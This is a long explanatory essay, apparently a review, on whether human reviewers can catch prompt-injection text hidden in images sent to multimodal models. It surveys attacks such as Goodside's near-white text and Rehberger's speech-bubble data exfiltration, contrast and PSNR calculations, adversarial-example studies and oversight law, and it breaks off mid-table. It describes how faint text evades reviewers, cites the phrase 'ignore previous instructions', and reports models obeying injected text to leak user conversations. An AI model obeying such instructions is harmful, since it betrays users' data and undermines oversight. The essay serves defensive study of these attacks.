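# Human visual inspection as a safeguard for images given to multimodal models

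## What reviewers look at and what the model receives

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images as well as text and can read writing inside the images. Embedded text is writing that forms part of an image's pixels, whether or not a person notices it. Many organisations that use these models rely on a human reviewer to look at an image, document or proposed action and decide whether to approve it. How well reviewers catch embedded text became a practical question in autumn 2023, when OpenAI let GPT-4 users upload images.

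On 14 October 2023 Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, posted an image that looked like an empty white square. When he asked GPT-4 what the image said, the model replied that it did not know and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora had a 10% off sale. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) explained that Goodside had written off-white text on the white background, telling the model not to describe the text, to claim ignorance and to mention the sale. Goodside's post, which DailyAI reproduced, offered the square as an unobtrusive web background. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* summed up the problem as "People can't see this text", which was a reporter's impression and not a measurement.

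The attacks also worked when anyone could read the text, as in two more examples that Willison collected from the same days. Meet Patel made an image with instructions in black letters to stop describing the picture and say hello, and the model did. Johann Rehberger drew a robot with speech bubbles containing instructions to put a summary of the user's conversation in a web address on his server. GPT-4 complied, and the private text appeared in his server logs.

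### How a model reads an image

Companies publish little about how their commercial models work internally, so the clearest descriptions come from open models. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a small document-reading model with three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words, merging each two-by-two block of patches into one to keep the input short. The language model takes the resulting image tokens as part of its input and predicts the text that comes next.

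Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts text in an image into characters. A multimodal model needs no separate OCR program because it reads the text itself. Reviewers therefore have no transcript to check unless somebody builds a tool that produces one.

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) put random English words on photographs, asked four open models to transcribe them, and traced which attention heads (components that fetch information from elsewhere in the input) carried the words to the output. Disabling the top-scoring tenth of the heads left the models unable to transcribe the words. When the researchers applied the same heads to a bird's wing, one model produced the word "feathers", so the heads used for reading can also name things. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that in two families of models, the heads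 for reading images overlap with those for retrieving and copying text in general.

Text in an image therefore ends up in much the same place in a model as typed text. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) located where it enters by comparing a model's internal activity on photographs of signs, labels and screens with its activity on the same photographs with the text painted out. Removing that difference from the model's processing cut reading accuracy by up to 69.6 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-4B, where the effect peaked about halfway through the layers. In two other model families, it peaked much nearer the start. They tested models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on text that occurs naturally in photographs. Their results explain the route that embedded text takes through a model, but don't establish how faint a text a model can read.

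### Why the model may follow what it reads

Prompt injection means placing text in material that a model processes so that the model treats the text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from other content. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely. Willison made the same point more bluntly in 2023, writing that models are "gullible" and have to be, since following instructions is what makes them useful.

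Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Images, file attachments and tool outputs have "no authority by default". A model that followed this rule would report Goodside's hidden text as something it had found in the picture. The *Model Spec* also says that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect the rules. In March 2026 OpenAI still described the ranking as the core of its approach.

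Training of this kind has had a large effect. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic tested agents that operate a computer's graphical interface against an attacker who refines each attempt. Without extra safeguards and with extended reasoning switched on, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, compared with 7.14% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In web browsing the figures were 3.70% and 31.5%, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded once Anthropic switched on software that screens incoming material and outgoing actions. On a separate benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover all kinds of prompt injection; only some of the browser attacks reached the model through screenshots. Still, they suggest that a reviewer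 in 2026 is there to catch the few attacks that get past the model and the software. Those attacks matter because a single web page containing one can reach every agent that visits it.

### Three review jobs

Reviewers see the least when they approve an agent's actions. An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. Anthropic's examples for a browser agent include opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that a person approve every payment, use of credentials, data export, change of access and destructive operation. The reviewer typically gets a short description of the proposed action and can allow or refuse it, but may never see the image that led the agent to propose it. There is often no deadline, but the task can't continue until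 the reviewer answers, and the reviewer usually wants it done.

Suppose an agent reads a scanned invoice in which faint text gives a different bank account. The approval prompt shows a payment to a familiar supplier, so the reviewer can catch the fraud only by comparing the account number with another record.

Upload moderators see the image, usually as one item in a long queue and often for only seconds, and decide whether it may enter the system. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) describe this role as a gatekeeper, which may be a human or a machine. They point out that the gatekeeper cannot reject every image that contains text, because by a count they cite, half of the images in LAION-2B, a widely used collection of web images, contain some. A moderator therefore has to judge what the text is for. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker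 who varies the wording from image to image will look less suspicious than one who repeats it. This is plausible, but they did not test it with human gatekeepers. Their own attack texts were single words in solid yellow, which were meant to make a model misclassify the image and were easy for anyone to see.

Document checkers have more time, commonly minutes per item, and they read for content. A recruiter decides whom to interview, an editor decides whether a manuscript goes forward, and a clerk checks whether a filing is in order. In David C's example of prompt injection, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Daniel Feldman had already shown a version of this in 2023 with an image of a résumé. Unlike a photograph, a document file such as a PDF can carry a text layer, the selectable text stored in the file, which can differ from what the page shows.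 Some systems give the model a picture of the page, some give it the text layer and some give it both, and a recruiter looking at the page on a screen cannot tell which.

### Three ways for inspection to fail

In each of these jobs, a reviewer can approve something that contains an injected instruction. These mistakes look alike from the outside, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

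Reviewers sometimes do not see what the model receives. The clearest example is an approval prompt that omits the screenshot. A PDF's text layer can also differs from the visible page, and software may resize an image before passing it to the model, which can make content appear that was not visible in the original. Care and training cannot help in these cases because the reviewer never sees the relevant content.

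In other cases the text is on the reviewer's screen but too faint for the eye to detect. This is true of Goodside's white square, at least on most screens. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a later demonstration in which researchers at the browser company Brave put nearly invisible commands into screenshots. Showing the reviewer exactly the same image as the model would not help in these cases unless something also made the text stand out.

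The remaining failure is that reviewers overlook text they could easily read if they knew where to look. It may be in a corner of a busy photograph, on the ninth page of a contract, or in a speech bubble that a hurried moderator takes for part of a joke. Enhancing the image may help a little by making the words more prominent, but the reviewer still has to look at them and recognize that they matter.

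The failures can also combine. A reviewer who sees the screenshot behind an agent's request may find it blank, and one who has a tool for revealing faint text may not bother to use it on the four-hundredth item of the day.

### How faint is faint

Web designers have a standard measure of how far text stands out from its background, the contrast ratio. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, defines it as

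(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The added 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white gives 1.05/0.05, or 21:1, the maximum. Two identical colours give 1:1.

Text in grey level 250 (0 is black and 255 is white) on a white background has a contrast ratio of about 1.04:1. The accessibility minimum for ordinary text is 4.5:1, and the palest grey that reaches it on white is level 118. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula for converting grey level to luminance. Dividing 250 by 255 gives 0.980. Adding 0.055 and dividing by 1.055 gives 0.981, and raising that to the power 2.4 gives a luminance of about 0.956. (The formula weights red, green and blue separately, but in a grey they are equal and the weights add up to one.)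 The contrast ratio is then 1.05/1.006.

The 4.5:1 contrast ratio is a design guideline, not the point at which people stop seeing text. W3C started from an older standard that sets 3:1 as the minimum for people with normal vision, and multiplied it by 1.5 to allow for the contrast sensitivity that people with 20/40 vision typically lose. Most readers can read plenty of text below 4.5:1, though it is unpleasant. The guideline exempts text that is "not visible to anyone", since its purpose is to help people read text they are meant to read.

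The formula also leaves out some of what determines whether a person sees a given piece of text. Larger letters with thicker strokes are readable at lower contrast, which is why W3C relaxes its minimum to 3:1 for large type. The smoothing that browsers apply to thin letters can make them fainter than their nominal colour. Screen quality, brightness settings and viewing distance matter too. At 1.04:1, huge letters might be visible on a good monitor at close range, but small ones would almost certainly be invisible on a dim phone. The screen doesn't affect the file, which stores 250 and 255 as different numbers. Quorum's programming lesson *Luminance and Color Contrast* covers the limitations of the current formula and a different algorithm that may come with the next version of the guidelines. A ratio near 1:1 is good reason to expect reviewers to miss text, but only a test with people and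 screens can establish what they miss.

### Measuring a reviewer

Tests of this kind report a hit rate, the share of altered items that the reviewer flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered items that the reviewer flags. Prevalence, which describes the workload, is the share of all reviewed items that contain what the reviewer is looking for.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 uploads, 10 contain injected text, a prevalence of 0.1%. A moderator flags 8 of those 10 and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is about 1%, but because so few uploads contain injected text, 100 of her 108 flags are wrong.

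A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A moderator who blocked every picture with visible writing would catch every visible injection, but if ordinary uploads resemble LAION-2B, she would also block about half of them. When a reviewer is not shown the text or cannot see it, altered and unaltered items look the same to her, so she will flag both at the same rate. Reviewers with a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 30% would therefore be guessing.

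## The argument that looking at an image cannot show what a model reads

One argument holds that a capable attacker can reduce any reviewer to guessing, however hard she looks:

1. Some images carry content that a model reads and a person does not perceive.
2. An attacker can choose images from that set.
3. The reviewer judges an image only by how it looks.
4. So a clean appearance is no evidence that an image from this attacker is safe.

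The conclusion follows if the premises hold. A clean appearance is evidence that an image is harmless only if harmless images look clean more often than harmful ones do, and this attacker sends only images that look clean. However, some of the premises are less certain than others.

### Patterns that models use and people miss

The idea that models respond to things people miss is older than multimodal models. It comes from research on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier mislabel them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifiers were picking up real patterns in photographs that people do not perceive, whereas researchers had tended to treat the errors as quirks of the models.

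"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct category. It is robust if the correlation holds even after an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the classifier on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can manipulate it.

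To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they picked a new category at random, altered the pixels slightly until a standard classifier chose that category, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". They then trained a new classifier on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

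The visible content of the training pictures was almost unrelated to their labels, so the new classifier must have learned mainly from the alterations. In a harder test, the researchers gave all the pictures in each category the label of another category, so that relying on visible content would give wrong answers. The classifier still scored 43.7%. They do not claim that every adversarial example arises this way. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the result, suggests that people may miss these features because their eyes are not sharp enough or because they can't take in patterns spread across a whole image.

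Later researchers have disputed what the result means. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with four training methods, three of which do not use labels. On CIFAR-10, under the least favourable method, the features that people cannot see gave only 31% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, while the robust features gave 79%. They concluded that the invisible features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that no explanation is widely accepted. They propose that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another, and an attacker can add up many small interferences into a large error. Their experiments support a link between this interference and vulnerability to attack in both directions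 in toy models, but in only one direction in a real classifier.

A reviewer faces the same problem whichever account is right, since on all of them the classifier reacts to something she does not notice. Which account is right would matter more if training could close the gap. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers that had been trained to resist small alterations. They generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of these classifiers disagree and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each classifier predicted a person's choice about as well as a coin toss (48.6% to 51.3%) on images made to provoke disagreement with it, while the majority view of the other participants predicted that choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that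 played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

All of this concerns classifiers choosing a category, and embedded text is a simpler case. The off-white letters in Goodside's square were ordinary letters, so explaining how a model could read them requires no theory of hidden features. In a 2026 post, researchers at Cisco reported that small changes to images made degraded text readable to some models. They say the text remained illegible to people, but they report no test with human participants.

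There is good evidence that models use information people tend to overlook, and a few demonstrations show that this can include whole sentences. The claim that people would miss this information is less well supported. For text, it rests largely on what the people who made the images could see themselves.

### What an attacker can choose

An attacker can look at an image as a reviewer would and discard any version in which he notices writing. He can also test whether a model responds to the image, even without using the target model, because alterations made against one model often work on others. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because models trained on similar data learn similar features.

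His choice has limits, however. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found in *Reading Between the Pixels* that text degraded enough to be hard to see also loses much of its effect on models. A model may also read an instruction but decline to follow it, as Claude Opus 5 nearly always did in Anthropic's tests. Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that, for the subtlest alterations, slightly rotating or rescaling the picture is usually enough to restore the correct classification.

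Zhou and Firestone also propose their "knowable noise" conjecture. If an alteration is visible, works across different models and conditions, and fools a system that recognises objects about as well as people do, they expect it to look to people something like the object the machine mistakes it for. If they are right, attackers who need a robust attack may have to use one that people can recognise. But the conjecture covers only visible alterations, so it offers little protection against someone who uploads a file directly and doesn't need the alteration to survive being photographed.

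Attackers therefore have fewer usable images than one might infer from the argument, and the number falls further as developers train models to ignore instructions found in images, but the argument holds as long as one image works.

Whether a reviewer judges only by appearance depends on her job. A moderator who sees a picture, a queue and two buttons more or less does, but someone who compares an invoice with the supplier's records or judges an agent's action by its likely consequences does not. The argument applies only to inspecting images, not to these other kinds of checking.

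### Evidence that people perceive some of it

The argument is strongest if people are simply blind to what models pick up. Experiments suggest that they are not.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed image alterations to fool ten classifiers, each with an added layer that blurred the image as the eye does. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two categories such as cat and dog. On some trials both answers were wrong. For example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" might appear with only "cat" and "dog" as options. On these trials, participants chose the category the image had been altered towards more often than chance.

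When the correct answer was among the choices, 29 of the 35 people in the cat-and-dog sessions were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones. To test whether the alteration was just spoiling the picture, the researchers also added it upside down, and 22 of the 35 were less accurate with it the right way up than upside down. The alterations were large enough to notice on the screen, and people with unlimited time generally still recognised the animal.

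Zhou and Firestone gave people more time and explained the task to them. In eight experiments with 1,800 participants, the task was usually to guess what a machine had called an image that fooled it. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns, each shown with the machine's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. Participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Another experiment used photographs altered by a small patch in the corner, and 87% of participants did better than chance.

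A 2020 reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reported that people's agreement with classifiers was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. The agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it fell to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. Zhou and Firestone had themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon.

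The most relevant experiments for a reviewer used alterations about as faint as Goodside's text. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph did not show a cat, but the researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different category. In each of three such experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, people more often chose the version that the classifiers favoured. With the smallest alteration, at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, participants in the experiment described here chose that version on 52% of trials, while a neural network that had not been used to make the alterations did so on 85.3%.

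These results suggest that people aren't completely blind to alterations, but they don't show that people would notice one while reviewing images at work. In a forced-choice task, participants know that there is something to find and roughly what it is. They are also given the possible answers, and Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people could easily name the machine's label without them. In the side-by-side task, participants could compare two versions of the image, whereas a moderator sees only one. The alteration could also sway participants without their noticing anything odd, but a moderator has to become suspicious enough to stop the queue.

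The size of the effect matters as well. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, allows a rough conversion from one task to another. Choosing correctly between two pictures 52% of the time corresponds to a sensitivity of

d′ = √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 0.07

where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve and zero means no ability to tell the pictures apart. A reviewer with this sensitivity who flags 1% of harmless images would flag about 1.2% of altered ones. The conversion is only illustrative, since the participants were judging how cat-like a picture was and nobody asked them to look for tampering. It does show how an effect can be statistically solid across hundreds of people and nearly worthless to one person deciding about one image.

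These alterations also differ in kind from text. They can slightly bias a person towards choosing "cat" without the person knowing why, but a reviewer has to be able to read an instruction to change a bank account number before they can object to it.

### No guarantee is not the same as no use

With these limits, the premises support the conclusion that visual inspection cannot guarantee an image is safe. The stronger conclusion that people sometimes draw, that inspection is useless, would follow only if every attacker were as careful as the one in the argument.

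The hypothetical moderator from the previous section caught 8 of the 10 injections in her 10,000 uploads. Of the 9,892 uploads she did not flag, 2 contained an injection, so her inspection reduced the share from 0.1% to 0.02%. Now suppose all 10 injections come from attackers who send only images that she cannot distinguish from harmless ones. She would flag these at her false-alarm rate of about 1%, so she would probably catch none of them, and the share would stay at about 0.1%.

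Real attackers are likely to be a mix of careful and careless. If 5 out of 10 are careful and all get past the reviewer, and she catches the careless ones at her usual rate, she stops about 4 and lets about 6 through. Her review may well be worth paying for, but it would be a poor reason to give the model access to a bank account.

Some attacks are careless. Patel's black lettering and Rehberger's speech bubbles both worked in 2023 with text that anyone could read. If nobody looks at images, attackers have no reason to hide anything and can use whatever text works best on the model. A reviewer pushes them towards fainter text, which tends to work less well. But once attackers know what she catches, her hit rate on last year's attacks will overstate how well she does on new ones.

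### What a better display could repair

The three ways for inspection to fail differ in how much a better display can do about them.

When software doesn't show the reviewer what the model receives, changing the software can largely fix the problem. A preview of the image after all resizing and conversion would reveal writing that appears only when the picture is shrunk. An approval screen could include the screenshot that led to the proposed action, and a document viewer could show the text layer beside the page.

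Faint text is harder to deal with. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss the tiniest alterations because of the limits of their eyes and monitors, and that how they recognise objects may matter little. This is encouraging for hidden writing, because a display that stretched the contrast enough could make the letters readable. Stretching the contrast would help much less with the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Elsayed and colleagues note that people see no meaningful structure in a typical alteration of this sort when it is magnified until it is visible. A reviewer might learn that a pattern was there without learning what it would do to the model.

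A list of all the text in an image might help a reviewer notice readable text she overlooked, provided the OCR software detects the same text as the model. Practice might also help with unfamiliar material. Zhou and Firestone's participants got better at matching labels to static-like images over the trials, but this is weak evidence because there were only eight such images.

An attacker can respond to a new display by choosing images that also look clean on it. This is harder, because the image must look clean in several forms and still work on the model. To defeat the argument completely, a display would have to show everything that influences the model in a form people can understand. Ilyas and colleagues doubt this is possible while models rely on features that mean nothing to people, because an explanation would have to either omit those features or be unintelligible.

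### When the rules require a person to look

Organisations often add human review because a rule, a customer or an insurer expects it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that these policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because they give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

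Green's argument also applies to images, though he was not writing about them. Suppose a company requires an employee to approve each image before an agent receives it, and an image containing an instruction in near-white text gets through. The company will have a record that the employee looked at the image and clicked "approve". She could not have seen the text, yet the company can describe the incident as her mistake. The company may also have decided to deploy the agent because it had the approval step.

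Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for anomalies and override its output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports and to miss what it leaves out. High-risk uses include software that filters job applications, so a recruiter who checks CVs alongside a model is the kind of overseer the article covers.

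The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

One reply to Green is that a provider can't comply with the Act by hiring reviewers alone, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to withstand inputs designed to make them fail. This is a fair reply, but Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), finds that the Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. He agrees that overseers are fallible and concludes that institutions should plan for it, for example by having several people decide together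 and by making overseers answerable for their decisions. Such measures help with inattention and bad incentives, but they do little about faint text, because every reviewer will see the same blank square.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer looking at Goodside's square may lack only the knowledge, and a better display could supply some of it.

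Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit that evidence to public review. He does not propose removing people. For image inspection, an organisation could provide this evidence by measuring its own reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate on their usual screens and at their usual pace, using images from someone trying to get past them.

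## Experiments on whether people notice altered images

Researchers who call embedded text invisible have often tested it only on models. Their results show how faint text can become before a model stops reading it, but not whether a reviewer would see it. Experiments with people have mostly used hidden pictures, noise or recoloured photographs, so their results only partly apply to faint text.

### Text that researchers call invisible

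Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested models on instructions written in images. They describe the instructions as nearly imperceptible to people but did not test whether people could read any of them. The text was at 25% opacity, near-black (grey level 5) on black, or near-white (grey level 250) on white. They asked each model to output the instruction in the image and counted only exact matches. Most models still had a high success rate, especially with the near-black and near-white text.

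A reviewer would probably find some of this text much easier to see than the rest. The near-white text has a contrast ratio of about 1.04:1, and the near-black text about 1.03:1. Black letters at 25% opacity on a white page would look pale, with a ratio of about 1.8:1, but many people could read them at an ordinary size.

Models that could read the text did not always follow it. In a separate test, the text was an instruction to answer "sorry" to a question about the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, complied 90.3% of the time when the text was fully opaque and 49.0% of the time at 25% opacity. Several smaller models could read the instructions well but almost never followed them, even at full opacity.

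Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured how much less often attacks succeed when the text is harder to see. They added instructions to ordinary photographs and counted how often GPT-4-turbo followed them instead of describing the picture. The most effective wordings worked every time in bright purple letters. When the researchers blended the letters most thoroughly into the background, at most 10% of attempts worked, because the model often failed to detect the text. Their best low-contrast setting worked 64% of the time, but the same wording worked only 18% of the time when the letters were closest to the background colour. Shrinking purple letters to a third of their size cut the success rate across eight wordings from 38% to zero.

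This helps reviewers only if people can see the text that models can still read. Nagaraja and colleagues say that their low-contrast text is inconspicuous, but they report no test with viewers. They also tested only one model, which is now old. Newer models may read fainter text, although developers have also trained them to ignore instructions in images. If a model can read text too faint for people to see, an attacker can use a contrast between the model's limit and the human limit. Both papers give information about the model's limit but not the human one.

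### Similarity scores and human judgement

Instead of asking viewers, researchers often calculate a score that compares the altered image with the original. A common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log10(255² / MSE)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the squared difference between the two images at each pixel, averaged over all the pixels. A higher PSNR means a smaller average change.

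Suppose a white image contains writing that is 5 grey levels darker than the background and covers 5% of the pixels. The squared difference is 25 in the letters and zero elsewhere, so the MSE is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 and the PSNR is about 47 dB. A one-megapixel white image with no writing but a speck of 19 black pixels has an MSE of 19 × 255² / 1,000,000, or about 1.24, so its PSNR is also about 47 dB. A viewer might notice the speck at once and never see the writing, which is the only one of the two changes that can carry an instruction.

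The PSNR score also depends on how much of the image is unchanged. If the same faint letters appear in a white image with four times as many pixels, the PSNR rises by about 6 dB, although the letters look exactly the same.

An experiment with people shows the same weakness in two other measures of average change. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks that add noise to a photograph so that a model describes a different picture. None of the attacks changed any pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. Ten people each looked at 40 images, 10 per attack, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images and 54% of the SSA-CWA images, even though SSA-CWA makes slightly larger changes on both measures. The measures did correctly separate these two attacks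 from two subtler ones, whose images participants picked about 30% of the time.

All 40 images were altered, but the researchers had told participants that exactly half were, and everyone had to pick 20. These percentages therefore show only which attacks looked worse than others, not how often people detect altered images.

*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) relies partly on similarity scores, including a target PSNR above 35 dB, to argue that people would not notice instructions hidden in small pixel changes. A white one-megapixel image would still meet that target if 300 of its pixels were turned black, which is enough to write a short word in small print.

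Pathade also reports a test in which 150 people looked at pairs of original and altered images and were right 54.2% of the time. Pathade describes this as not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.089), but the reported 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0% excludes 50% and implies a p-value below 0.01. Because these figures contradict each other, the test is poor evidence that the changes were invisible.

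Even a correct p-value of 0.089 would not show that the alterations were invisible, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that avoids this mistake. Participants first pass a colour-blindness test and a practice round. They then rate 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), along with a few extra images that serve as attention checks. An attack counts as imperceptible only if it passes an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by no more than 0.2 points.

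Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants, and all six failed to go unnoticed. Three of the attacks recoloured photographs and three used image-generating models. In the recolouring experiments, real photographs had average ratings of 0.92 to 1.03, while altered ones averaged −1.06 to −1.69. The gaps were between 2.0 and 2.7 points, at least about ten times the permitted difference. The simplest of the three recolouring attacks was the least obvious.

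As in upload moderation, participants saw images one at a time and usually had no original for comparison. They spent an average of 6 to 8 seconds on each. However, they knew they were looking for modified images, and half of the images were modified. The alterations changed colours or content over large parts of the picture, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would notice pale lettering. They are still a reason to distrust papers that call an attack "imperceptible" unless the researchers have tested it on people.

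Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could replace human viewers, since a full study costs about £215 per attack. GPT-4o consistently detected the altered images for only four of the six attacks. They suggest using a model for a preliminary check and people for the final test.

### Noticing tampering without a warning

In most reviewing jobs, nobody warns the reviewer that a particular image may be altered. Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, tested people without such a warning. They used images that show something different after software shrinks them for a model. At full size, one might look like a dog with some faint dots, but the model would receive an image of a cat.

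The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and classes in computer science and related fields. Of 129 responses, 78 met their requirements. Participants had an average of 3.29 years' experience in computer science but less than five months in industry.

Each participant had to work out why an image classifier was performing badly on photographs of cats and dogs. They saw a description of the model and a selection of its training images, ranked the possible causes and explained their choice. Every photograph they saw had been altered. The researchers had paired pictures that contrasted strongly, which makes the dots more visible, so this was a fairly easy version of the attack to notice.

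On average, participants correctly ranked the training images as the most likely cause, ahead of the model's settings and its design. But only 2 of the 78 (2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 9%) said someone had tampered with the images, and 5 more mentioned noise. Others wrote that the dogs had too many cat features or that the sample was biased.

When the researchers later revealed the attack, 49% of participants said they had considered that possibility. Some may have thought of it without writing it down. People also tend to overestimate in hindsight what they knew, so their earlier written answers are better evidence.

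The researchers then explained how the attack works, described the dots it leaves, and gave participants a quiz with seven images, three of them altered. Averaged across images, participants flagged altered images 57.29% of the time and unaltered ones 37.11% of the time. People who had only just learned of the attack flagged more of both the altered and the unaltered images than people who already knew about it. This suggests that the explanation affected them at least partly by making them more suspicious of images in general.

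There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to embedded text. Most participants were students, and with only seven quiz images, one unusual picture could shift the averages noticeably. The altered images also hid pictures, not writing. Someone who has never heard of the attack would make nothing of faint dots, but would have a good idea of what was wrong after making out the words "ignore previous instructions". On the other hand, nearly all the participants failed to suspect tampering, even though they had more technical knowledge than most reviewers and already knew that something was wrong.

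### Sensitivity and readiness to flag

A reviewer can raise her hit rate just by flagging more images. The measure of sensitivity from the previous section, d′ ("d prime"), separates this from her ability to tell altered images from unaltered ones. For yes-or-no judgements, the formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

As before, z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The idea is that each image makes the reviewer more or less suspicious, and that altered images make her somewhat more suspicious on average. She flags any image that exceeds her personal threshold. If she lowers the threshold, her hit rate and her false-alarm rate both rise, but d′ stays the same, because it measures the distance between the averages for altered and unaltered images in standard deviations. (The model assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds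 of image.)

A d′ of 1 could mean flagging 69% of altered images and 31% of unaltered ones, and a d′ of 2 could mean 84% and 16%. For the participants in Kelly and colleagues' quiz,

d′ = z(0.5729) − z(0.3711) ≈ 0.18 − (−0.33) ≈ 0.5

This sensitivity is much higher than the 0.07 or so estimated earlier for Veerabadran and colleagues' faintest alterations, but still too low for most reviewing jobs. Few organisations could accept a moderator who flags more than a third of harmless uploads. With the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold, a moderator who flagged only 1% of harmless uploads would catch about 3% of the altered images.

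In a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants looked at 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and labelled each as altered or clean. When the noise changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels, participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. When it changed them by up to 8 levels, participants identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

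The table compares these results with the quiz. The last column uses d′ to estimate how many altered images a reviewer would catch if she flagged only 1% of unaltered ones.

| Experiment | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | d′ | Estimated hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, after the explanation | 57.3% | 37.1% | 0.5 | 3% |
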